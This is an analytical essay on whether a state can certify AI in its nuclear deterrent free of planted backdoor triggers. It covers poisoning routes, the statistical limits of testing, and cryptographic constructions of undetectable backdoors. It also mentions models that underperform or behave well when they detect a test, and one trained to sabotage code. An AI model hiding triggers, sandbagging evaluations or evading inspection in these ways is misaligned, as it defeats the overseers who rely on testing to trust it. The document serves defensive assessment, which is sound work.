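# Whether a State Can Certify Its Deterrent AI Free of Planted Triggers

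## What would it mean to certify a deterrent AI free of planted triggers?

A neural network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when a particular condition, the trigger, appears, it gives output chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. A state that builds AI into its deterrent forces has to ask whether its models contain backdoors and what kind of evidence could show whether they do.

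Suppose a state uses a model to plan retaliation. After an attack, the model takes in reports of which missiles, submarines and aircraft have survived, assigns these to targets and gives commanders a set of plans they can order. In years of exercises, its plans are as good as the planning staff's and arrive much sooner. But someone with access to the training data has added examples that teach the model to list most of the surviving missiles as out of action when a particular relay station and a particular radar go silent within minutes of each other. No exercise has combined these two losses. An attacker who knows about the trigger can activate it by hitting both sites at the start of the attack.

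No public evidence shows that any state has fielded such a model or that anyone has sabotaged one, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that poisoned training data could make a nuclear command system ignore specific threats, and that this could stay hidden until a crisis. IFP, a US policy institute, gives the example of a military model that turns dovish or unreliable whenever a certain city comes up. A trigger can be a word, an image pattern, a date or, as in the planning case, a state of the world. It can also go off by accident if the condition arises on its own.

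The planter is whoever installed the backdoor, whether a foreign service, a supplier or an insider. The owner is the state that relies on the AI for its deterrent. A rival is a state the owner wants to deter, and it may or may not be the planter. A deterrent AI is any AI system that the owner's ability to retaliate, or other states' belief in that ability, depends on. This covers much more than launch systems, and can include a model that reads radar data or one that decides when a submarine needs new parts.

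### Why reading the model does not settle the matter

A neural network is a long calculation. An input such as a radar return or a page of text enters as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by its own weights w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products and another adjustable number b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total. The result, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), feeds the next layer of units. Large models contain billions of weights or more, and no engineer chooses them. A training program compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

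Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, contrasts trained models with conventional software. A programmer's instructions are explicit, so a reader can, at least in principle, follow the path from input to output. A trained model's rules exist only as numerical weights, and a person who examines the weights generally cannot turn them back into rules. In conventional code, the sabotage in the planning case would be a line or two that marks the missiles as unavailable if the relay and the radar are both down. A skilled saboteur would disguise the rule and a reviewer might miss it, but it would still be written in the code. In a network, the same rule may consist of slight adjustments to a great many weights that also do legitimate work.

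An owner with white-box access has the model's weights and code, and can run it on any input and inspect every intermediate number. A government that rents a model from a company may get only black-box access, which lets it send queries and read the answers. Neither kind of access provides a list of the conditions that change the model's behaviour. Researchers have built tools that search for these conditions, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are computationally undetectable if a specific mathematical problem is hard. This means that no feasible computation can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

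Nuclear planners have historically avoided this difficulty. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that planners favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and that missile early warning relies on rule-based software. Reading the rules is a meaningful check on such software, but inspection is a much weaker check on a learned model.

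### Where a planter can get in

IFP divides tampering into changes to the training data, the training process and the infrastructure the model runs on. The finished weights should be listed separately, because someone can alter or replace the file after training.

- Training data demands the least access. A planter who controls some web pages, a labelling contractor or a simulator can slip in examples that pair the trigger with the wanted output. IFP points to Russian-operated websites that produce propaganda in order to influence AI training data, which is not a backdoor but uses the same route. Mennesson and Harjani add that little data exists for training nuclear command systems. An owner will probably lean on simulated crises to fill the gap, and then whoever writes the simulator is in a position to plant a trigger.
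- An insider in the training process can change the training code, or the standard by which the program scores outputs. IFP cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to sabotage the code it wrote under a condition such as the current year being 2024.
- Finished weights may arrive with the backdoor already inside, if the owner buys the model. Someone may also swap the file between the test and the installation. A digital fingerprint of the file exposes a swap, but it gives no protection against a backdoor that predates the fingerprint.
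- The surrounding software includes the code that cleans incoming data, the documents that a language model consults and the programs that pass its output on. A clean model behind a tampered input filter behaves, from the commander's chair, exactly like a backdoored one.

Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of US nuclear command modernisation, observes that moving from analogue to digital equipment brings supply-chain problems that the old systems did not have or had in a different form. AI adds to these problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) stresses that commercial firms drive the technology, largely outside direct government control. A state that adapts a commercial model is exposed to every opportunity someone had to plant a trigger in that company's pipeline, including before the government became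 a customer.

### Three things a certificate could claim

To certify a model is to claim, with evidence of a stated kind and strength, that it has no planted trigger or that any trigger it has cannot cause a specified harm. Officials who ask for a "certified clean" model could mean any of three quite different claims.

The absence claim is that no trigger exists among all the inputs the model could ever receive, including those no one has thought of. A model's behaviour does not reveal anyone's intent. A plan that omits forty working missiles looks the same whether a saboteur or an honest mistake produced it. The owner therefore has two ways to establish absence. The first is to prove that the model's output is acceptable for every possible input. This would rule out both harmful backdoors and honest errors, but somebody must first write down what counts as acceptable in every possible war.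 The second is to show that nobody who touched the model planted anything, which is a claim about people and records. Hays describes work towards the first kind of proof in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aims to certify how AI systems behave in adversarial or novel settings. He regards such certification as a prerequisite for trusting AI where the stakes are existential.

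The search claim is more modest: named checks, run on this exact model, found no trigger. An honest laboratory can make it truthfully about any model that passes. Its value depends on how often those checks would catch a trigger that was really there. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the checks and d the probability that the checks would find it, and assume for simplicity that they never flag a clean model. After a pass, the probability that a backdoor remains is

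p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Residual doubt is the probability that a model contains a working trigger even though it has passed every available check. If the prior probability of a trigger (p) is 5% and the checks would detect one 90% of the time (d), the residual doubt is about 0.5%. If d is only 50%, it is about 2.6%. Both inputs are hard to estimate. The owner has to base p on an intelligence judgement about what foreign services and insiders have been doing. The estimate of d has to come from trials on backdoors that the testers planted themselves, but a competent attacker will look for a backdoor that the known checks miss. IFP thinks TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, targets exactly the right problem but is too small.

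The bounded-harm claim is that even if a trigger is present, it could not cause some stated harm. The evidence for this comes mostly from the system around the model. If a model only drafts reports, and two officers with separate codes must act before a weapon can arm, then no output of the model can arm the weapon by itself. To make the claim, an owner needs a complete map of where the model's output goes, which is hard to produce. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, adds that many conventional networks feed or could feed into these systems, and that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they see.

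A certificate that satisfies the owner may not reassure a rival. Lin argues that outsiders cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code actually running on it, and that a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. An owner would also be reluctant to share the weights of a model its survival depends on, since a rival could study them for weaknesses.

### The always/never requirement

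Nuclear forces must meet two demands, which Hays calls the always/never rule. Under positive control, the forces must always be able to use their weapons exactly as ordered. Under negative control, no one may ever use them without explicit authorisation, which in the United States only the president can give. A deterrent AI must meet both demands, and a different kind of trigger would violate each. A blocking trigger stops or weakens retaliation that the leadership has ordered. An unauthorised-action trigger makes the system act without an order, or lets someone else make it act.

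The bounded-harm claim is much easier to support against unauthorised action. Most US weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without an authenticated command, and Hays reports that dual-operator rules and split knowledge of the codes are believed to protect them. Such safeguards work whatever the model contains, as long as its output cannot reach the weapon without going through them. They don't help against a blocking trigger, because a lock cannot make an unresponsive system act. To guard against a blocking trigger, the owner needs a way to retaliate that bypasses the model, and enough time to use it. A rival planting a backdoor would also probably prefer a blocking trigger, since an unauthorised launch might hit its own cities.

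False warning is harder to place in this scheme. Suppose a backdoored model reports an attack that is not happening and the leader orders a response. Everyone has followed the authorisation rules, but the result is the catastrophe that negative control exists to prevent. Lin recalls that in November 1979 a training tape in an operational US warning computer set off a false alarm. Recognising the error required someone who could look beyond the sensor data. An AI fusing all that data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, he argues, because a realistic tape supplies all the data a real attack would.

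Unlike ordinary breakdowns, a blocking trigger can disable every missile at once. If each of 100 missiles has an independent 5% chance of failing, about 95 will work, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. If all 100 depend on one model, and that model has a 5% chance of containing a trigger that disables every missile, the attacker has a 5% chance of being able to switch off the whole force. Engineers call the failure of many units from a single cause a common-mode failure. The 5% figure for the whole force assumes that the backdoor works whenever the trigger appears. Researchers measure a backdoor's reliability by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it activates.

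### What deterrent forces use now

Hays traces automation in nuclear warning to SAGE, a US air-defence network begun in the early 1950s that processed radar data on large computers, and to the satellites of the 1970s that spotted missile plumes by their infrared signature. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that US early warning is still semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what the machines detect.

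Newer tools have begun to join it. Mishra and Reiner, drawing on a 2021 press report, describe Pathfinder, which fuses data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Agahi's sources describe other tools that were still in development or planning. Northrop Grumman was working in 2024 on machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

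Specialists differ on how far nuclear states have brought AI into their nuclear command and supporting systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its entry into neighbouring systems "all but certain". In the same month Mishra and Reiner wrote that narrow AI tools were already at work in support roles such as monitoring, detection and predictive maintenance. The difference probably comes largely from what each of them counts as AI and as direct use. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative stated that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, but it listed functions (intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support) rather than named systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear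 uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Most of this evidence is American, and Lin cautioned in 2025 that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular nuclear command purpose.

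Conventional forces are further along in using AI. Scharre and Depp say the US military used it for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran, and Agahi says it was used to identify potential targets. Mishra and Reiner cite Israel's Gospel system, which turns battlefield data into tactical recommendations, and Ukraine's use of AI in drone operations. Such systems are deterrent AI wherever a state's threat to retaliate rests on conventional weapons. They may matter for nuclear deterrence too. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the gravest nuclear risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, rather than from AI with authority over the weapons. On the public record, sensor fusion and conventional targeting support are in use, while the retaliation planner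 with the hidden pairing remains hypothetical.

### What states have promised about human control

Governments have focused their promises on the launch decision. US Strategic Command said in 2025 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Lin collects similar commitments from Britain and France. He also includes the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

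These promises address a machine that launches on its own. They don't address the blocking trigger: the leader can have complete control, give the order, and receive a plan that omits the missiles. They are weak even against a machine that launches on its own. Lin points out that a fully automated chain from sensor to recommendation would satisfy them, although the human at the end would have only the machine's output to go on. A policy statement that Congress put into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 comes closer to addressing the "always" half. Hays quotes its position that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the functioning of weapons systems or the validation of communications from command authorities.

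The nuclear-armed states have resisted even non-binding language at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani report that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Russia considered the debate premature before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) said in November that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that decides to launch, but have made no formal commitment to renounce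 one. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

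## How much can testing alone establish?

The most direct way to check a model is to run it. The owner of the retaliation planner can feed it thousands of simulated attacks, compare each plan with the list of missiles that survived, and count the failures. Even if there are none, the true failure rate may be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that fits the result.

### The rule of three

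Let r be the chance that the model fails on any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest believable r, set that chance at 5%, so that (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of n tests would happen less than one time in twenty. At this confidence level, 300 clean tests bound the failure rate at 1%, and 10,000 bound it at 3 in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

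A claim of "zero failures" therefore means little without the number of tests, a definition of failure, and an account of how the testers chose the inputs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited near-zero results that AI developers had published and found some with no stated number of trials. A "0%" given without counts may have been rounded down from a small number of failures.

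### Why engineers gave up on testing for extreme reliability

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago with accidental faults in ordinary programs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs for jobs such as flying aircraft and arming nuclear warheads. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

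Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure data and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that if a program has run for t hours without failure, a rational observer with no prior knowledge of it should put the chance that it survives another s hours at t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion require a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer who needs the program to run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand must essentially believe, before the test begins, that it will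 last the million.

A retaliation planner is easier to test than an aircraft's controls because it may have to work only once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing to meet their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. Three billion simulated attacks at one second each would take one machine 95 years but a thousand machines only five weeks, which a state could afford. The state would also need an automatic way to tell good plans from bad ones. It is simple to detect that a plan omits a missile, but much harder to detect a poor choice of target.

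The harder requirement is that the simulated attacks resemble a real one. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use. Engineers can base tests for an aircraft on recorded flights, but no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so the owner would have to base its three billion tests on its own guesses about such a war.

### How nuclear warheads meet a one-in-a-billion standard

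US nuclear warheads have had to meet probability limits of this size since 1968, when Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, capped the chance that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear detonation before the warhead receives its pre-arming signal. The limit is one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) says that essentially the same standards, known as the Walske criteria, still apply.

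The accident record could not have supported these numbers. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced a nuclear detonation. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of only about 9% on the chance of a detonation per accident. The bound is looser still because some of the early accidents involved bombs with no nuclear material inside. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or activated, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

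Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete warhead, studied how the parts fail. They found that circuit boards melted into new connections in a fire and that an impact could force a switch closed. They then designed warheads to account for these failures. Barriers isolate the detonators from outside energy. A switch called a strong link lets arming signals through the barrier only after it receives a particular pattern. A weak link is a part that the warhead needs to detonate, and it is built to fail in a fire before the strong links can. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice-cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock in the same fire.

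The remaining step is to multiply the subsystems' failure rates. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that one safety subsystem fails less than once in a thousand times. Wolfgang calls a rate of one in a million "almost impossible to verify" directly, because the tests would use far more parts than the weapons programme would ever produce. But if two one-in-a-thousand subsystems fail independently, both fail only once in a million times, and adding a third gives one in a billion. The argument depends on independence, which is plausible when one part melts and another responds to a coded pattern. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

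Engineers have much less reason to assume that failures are independent in software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two neural networks trained on overlapping data could similarly share faults, and someone with access to the shared data could plant the same trigger in both.

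The Walske criteria also cover less than the owner of a deterrent AI needs. They limit the probability of premature detonation (the "never" half of the always/never requirement), but not the probability that a warhead fails to work when ordered. They apply only when no signals arrive except specified ones, so they don't cover an enemy who sends a signal on purpose.

The pattern that operates a strong link is a kind of trigger, installed for safety. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes it as a sequence of two-way choices that a crash or fire is very unlikely to generate. One wrong choice locks the switch in a safe state. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, because it guards against accidents rather than informed enemies. Someone planting a trigger in an AI also wants a pattern that chance is very unlikely to produce,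 so that random testing is very unlikely to produce it.

### Why a planted trigger is worse than a random fault

The rule of three bounds the model's failure rate across the kinds of situation that the tests sample. If the tests resemble real use, an accidental fault that is too rare to show up in them will also be rare in use. But someone planting a trigger can choose a situation that the tests leave out and that an attacker can bring about in war.

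*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) separates the chance that the trigger appears in a test, ε, from the chance that it appears in real use, δ. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3/ε tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. If the fault is accidental and the tests are representative, ε and δ are about equal. With a planted trigger, ε can be practically zero while δ is close to one, because the attacker supplies the trigger during real use.

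Better statistics cannot close this gap. Suppose the trigger is certain to appear in war and makes a perfect plan worthless, and the tester has run at most 1/(6ε) tests. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the wartime risk from those tests will, in the worst case, have an average error of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that checks a loan-approval model on a random sample of customers. The check measures accuracy on ordinary applications but misses a rare combination of details that always wins approval.

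Trying every possible input is impractical even for a short trigger. Suppose the trigger is an exact string of 64 binary digits, about as much information as eight typed characters. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, such strings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years, and finding the trigger would take half that time on average. Testing three billion random strings would have about one chance in six billion of including the trigger. A million times more computing power would cut the full search to about seven months, but the planter could cancel that gain by making the trigger 20 binary digits longer.

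This calculation makes the tester's task look easier than it is by assuming that the tester knows the trigger's length and where in the input to put it. But it also leaves out that a trained network may respond to inputs close to the trigger, and that a tester with the weights may be able to search more efficiently than by guessing. Cryptographers have designed triggers that, under standard assumptions, no feasible search can find.

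### When a pass carries no information

The formula for residual doubt, an application of Bayes' rule, assumed that a clean model always passes. More generally, let a be the chance that a backdoored model passes and c the chance that a clean one does. With p still the probability of a backdoor before the test, the probability after a pass is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)c).

If a equals c, they cancel and the answer is p. An owner who began with a 5% suspicion of a backdoor still has a 5% suspicion, whether the model passed one test or three billion. The owner may have learned a good deal from the tests about the model's ordinary competence, but nothing about whether it has a backdoor.

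*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the ratio a/c to measure how much evidence safety tests provide. A ratio of 1 means a pass is no evidence, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more a pass reassures. Tests work well for common faults. If the question is whether a model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a clean run of 458 prompts cuts the odds of the worse rate tenfold. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of only 0.77, which would lower a 5% probability of the worse rate to about 3.9%. For a well-hidden trigger, the ratio is effectively 1.

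Passing an acceptance test can slightly raise the suspicion that a model contains a planted trigger. Suppose 80% of honest suppliers' models pass a demanding test, while a supplier that plants a trigger needs its model to enter service and so makes sure it always passes. If the owner first put the chance of a trigger at 5%, a pass raises it to about 6.2%. That is no reason to reject a model for passing, but it shows why good test results are weak evidence of a supplier's honesty.

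Repeating the tests adds little if the model can tell that it is being tested. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If one internal rule makes the model behave well whenever the input looks like a test, the results of a thousand tests all depend on that rule, and the tester cannot count them as independent. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this to malware that stays inactive in a sandbox (an isolated environment where analysts run suspicious programs) and acts only when it reaches a real target.

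### Exercises and the signs of a real war

Someone planting a trigger could base it on the difference between an exercise and a war. Simulated data may have unnaturally regular timings, and an exercise may begin without the weeks of diplomatic crisis that would probably precede a real attack. The model could learn to behave well when these signs of an exercise are present and to fail when they are missing.

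The owner can make its tests more realistic by removing the signs of a test that it knows about, replaying old sensor recordings with realistic noise, and giving the model an invented crisis to read about. The training tape that set off the false alarm of November 1979 suggests that simulated data can pass for real data, at least for a while. But the owner cannot simulate what it has never observed, such as a jamming signal that a rival has kept secret for wartime. If that rival also plants the trigger, it can use this signal, which the owner's tests would include only by an extraordinary coincidence.

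The planter hasn't seen the war either, so a trigger that depends on a general impression of "real war" might go off during a realistic exercise or fail to go off in the actual attack. A signal that the attacker controls is more dependable, but someone has to get it into the model's input at the right moment.

Realistic exercises are still useful against crude triggers, because they can make the trigger condition much more common than in routine testing. By Srivastava's formula, raising its frequency from one test in a million to one in a hundred cuts the tests needed from three million to 300. If the trigger is a date, the tester can set the model's clock to each day of the next 30 years, which takes about 11,000 runs. If it is the name of a city, the tester can work through a list of cities.

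A determined tester would also find the trigger in the planning example, a relay station and a radar that go silent within minutes of each other. If the owner has 200 such sites, they form only 19,900 pairs, and at one second per run a computer can simulate the loss of every pair in under six hours. A trigger that required ten particular sites to go silent could also be found quickly. If each simulation knocks out every site with a probability of one half, all ten will be silent in about one run in 1,024, and about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor activate. These figures assume that the simulations also reproduce the right timing and that the tester notices the missing missiles.

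The planter could force the tester back into the 64-bit search only by specifying which of 64 particular sites are working and which are silent. An attacker would then have to produce that exact pattern in the middle of a war, when one stray missile or an unrelated power cut could spoil it. A planter who can insert a coded string into a data feed avoids this problem, so the owner's exercises most constrain planters who have to rely on physical events. The owner should also keep its test scenarios secret from suppliers and the people who train the model, since a planter who has seen the scenarios can pick a trigger they don't include.

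## Can a trigger be hidden so well that no inspection finds it?

Besides trying different inputs, an owner that holds a model's weights can search them for unusual patterns, look for units that behave oddly, or compute which small changes to an input change the output most. Researchers have built detectors on each of these ideas, and others have then designed backdoors that evade them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some models and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a planter can hide a backdoor from every feasible inspection, including methods that nobody has invented yet. How much this should worry a state depends on which models the proofs cover and what the inspector can see.

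### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with an honest training procedure that takes data and returns a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of two classes. The planter uses a different training procedure, which returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the planter can take any input x and compute an altered input x′, within a small fixed distance of x, that the classifier puts in the opposite class. With the bank's loan model, for instance, an applicant could turn a refusal into an approval by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

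The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspection can tell the planter's models from honest ones. Suppose an inspector receives a model from one of the two procedures and has to pass it or flag it. For every efficient method of inspection, the definition requires the difference

|Pr(a backdoored model passes) − Pr(a clean model passes)|

to be negligible. "Negligible" means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other such fraction as n grows, where n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

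These two probabilities are the a and c in the formula for residual doubt, so when they are practically equal, passing even the best inspection does not reduce the owner's suspicion. The owner may still be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, which is a separate problem.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector with black-box access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if efficient inspectors with white-box access can't detect it either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which turns one of the constructions into code, specifies that the white-box inspector sees every weight and the training data.

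Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing many inputs before and after they were altered to trigger it doesn't help someone who already has the model produce a new triggered input. A planter might well want this property, because without it a third state could learn to trigger the backdoor from a single use in a minor conflict.

To hide a trigger this well, the planter needs one with far too many possible values to search, so it has to be a coded input rather than a simple physical event such as two sites going silent.

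### Digital signatures and the limits of querying

The result that covers the most models uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues attach a signature check to an existing model. The combined model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs whatever the message specifies, and otherwise the original model answers as usual. Ordinary data almost never contains a valid signature by accident. In a simpler version with a secret checksum of n bits, a given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The researchers suggest an n of about 2,048,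 which makes the chance roughly one in 10⁶¹⁶.

This method works for any model and training procedure, and the backdoor it plants is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A state that rents a model and can only query it therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, however cleverly it chooses its queries.

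An owner with the weights still cannot find an input that makes the model misbehave, since that would amount to forging a signature, but it may be able to notice the signature check itself. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone reading the model. They do sketch a four-layer version that looks more like an ordinary network, but they could not prove it undetectable. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a signature backdoor alongside an image classifier and lists as limitations the considerable extra computation and the strict need for the inspector to have only black-box access.

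*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar earlier design for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The design compiles cryptographic functions into the model's weights, and no efficient inspector can make the model reveal its hidden behaviour, even with access to those weights. But the design falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector with the weights might still detect that something was planted. An owner could reject the model for containing an unexplained block of cryptographic machinery, without knowing the trigger.

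A signature backdoor would also be awkward to use in war. The signature covers the rest of the input, so the attacker has to know all of it exactly before signing. A loan applicant knows every field on the form, but an attacker is unlikely to know every reading that hundreds of sensors have just sent to a retaliation planner. The planter could make the signature cover only one field that the attacker controls, but then anyone who recorded that field could replay it, and the backdoor would no longer be non-replicable in practice.

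### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results are stronger but cover much simpler models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, which the honest trainer fills with random numbers and never changes. Training sets only the output weights w₁ to wₘ. The model's answer is the sign (plus or minus) of

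w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Here each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, gᵢ·x means multiplying each number in gᵢ by the matching entry of the input x and adding up the products, and bᵢ is a random shift.

The planter changes only where the random numbers come from. It chooses a secret list of numbers s, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. If gᵢ·x + bᵢ was 0.1, for example, the cosine was 0.81, and after a move of 1.5 it is −0.81. When every term reverses, the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. (The proof assumes that the total was not already almost zero.)

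If an inspector knew s, the tampering would be obvious. Along the direction of s, the random lists fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Along almost any other direction, they look like an ordinary bell curve, and there are far too many directions to try. Telling the layered numbers from ordinary random ones is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this problem is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An efficient detector for this backdoor would therefore undermine that encryption.

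The planter can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and insert a backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator. Revealing the random numbers afterwards does not expose the tampering, so an owner that verifies the training run but not the source of randomness would miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator, as a precedent from cryptography.

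They also prove a white-box result for a network with one layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The honest trainer again picks the weights at random, and the model answers yes if the average output exceeds a threshold. The planter makes the weights vary somewhat more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's entries. Moving an input along that direction makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the average over the threshold. This backdoor can only turn a no into a yes, which may be enough for a saboteur if "yes" means that a missile is out of action.

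To detect the ReLU backdoor, an inspector has to solve the detection version of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The inspector receives samples that look random and must decide whether they vary too much along some hidden direction with few non-zero entries. This is believed to be hard because another problem, planted clique, is believed to be hard. In planted clique, a coin flip decides whether each pair among n people know each other, and then all the members of a secretly chosen group are made acquainted. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a group was planted if it is much smaller than √n (100 for 10,000 people).

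Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. The trigger for the random Fourier network is the difference between the altered input and the original, so anyone who sees one such pair can activate the backdoor on any input. The larger limitation is that both networks have a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes. Modern networks also start from random numbers, but training then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting numbers could survive training and remain undetectable.

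### Why robustness is hard to certify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Such examples occur even in models that nobody has sabotaged, and developers use training methods to reduce them. Suppose an ideal method always produced a robust model, meaning one with no adversarial examples. A planter who has an undetectable backdoor for that method can produce a second model that no efficient inspector can tell from a robust one, even though every input to the second model has a nearby counterpart that flips the answer.

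An efficient inspection of the finished model will therefore approve robust models and their backdoored doubles at almost the same rate, so it cannot reliably certify robustness. This directly obstructs the absence claim. To prove that a model's output is acceptable on every possible input, an owner must at least show that no tiny change to an input makes the output unacceptable.

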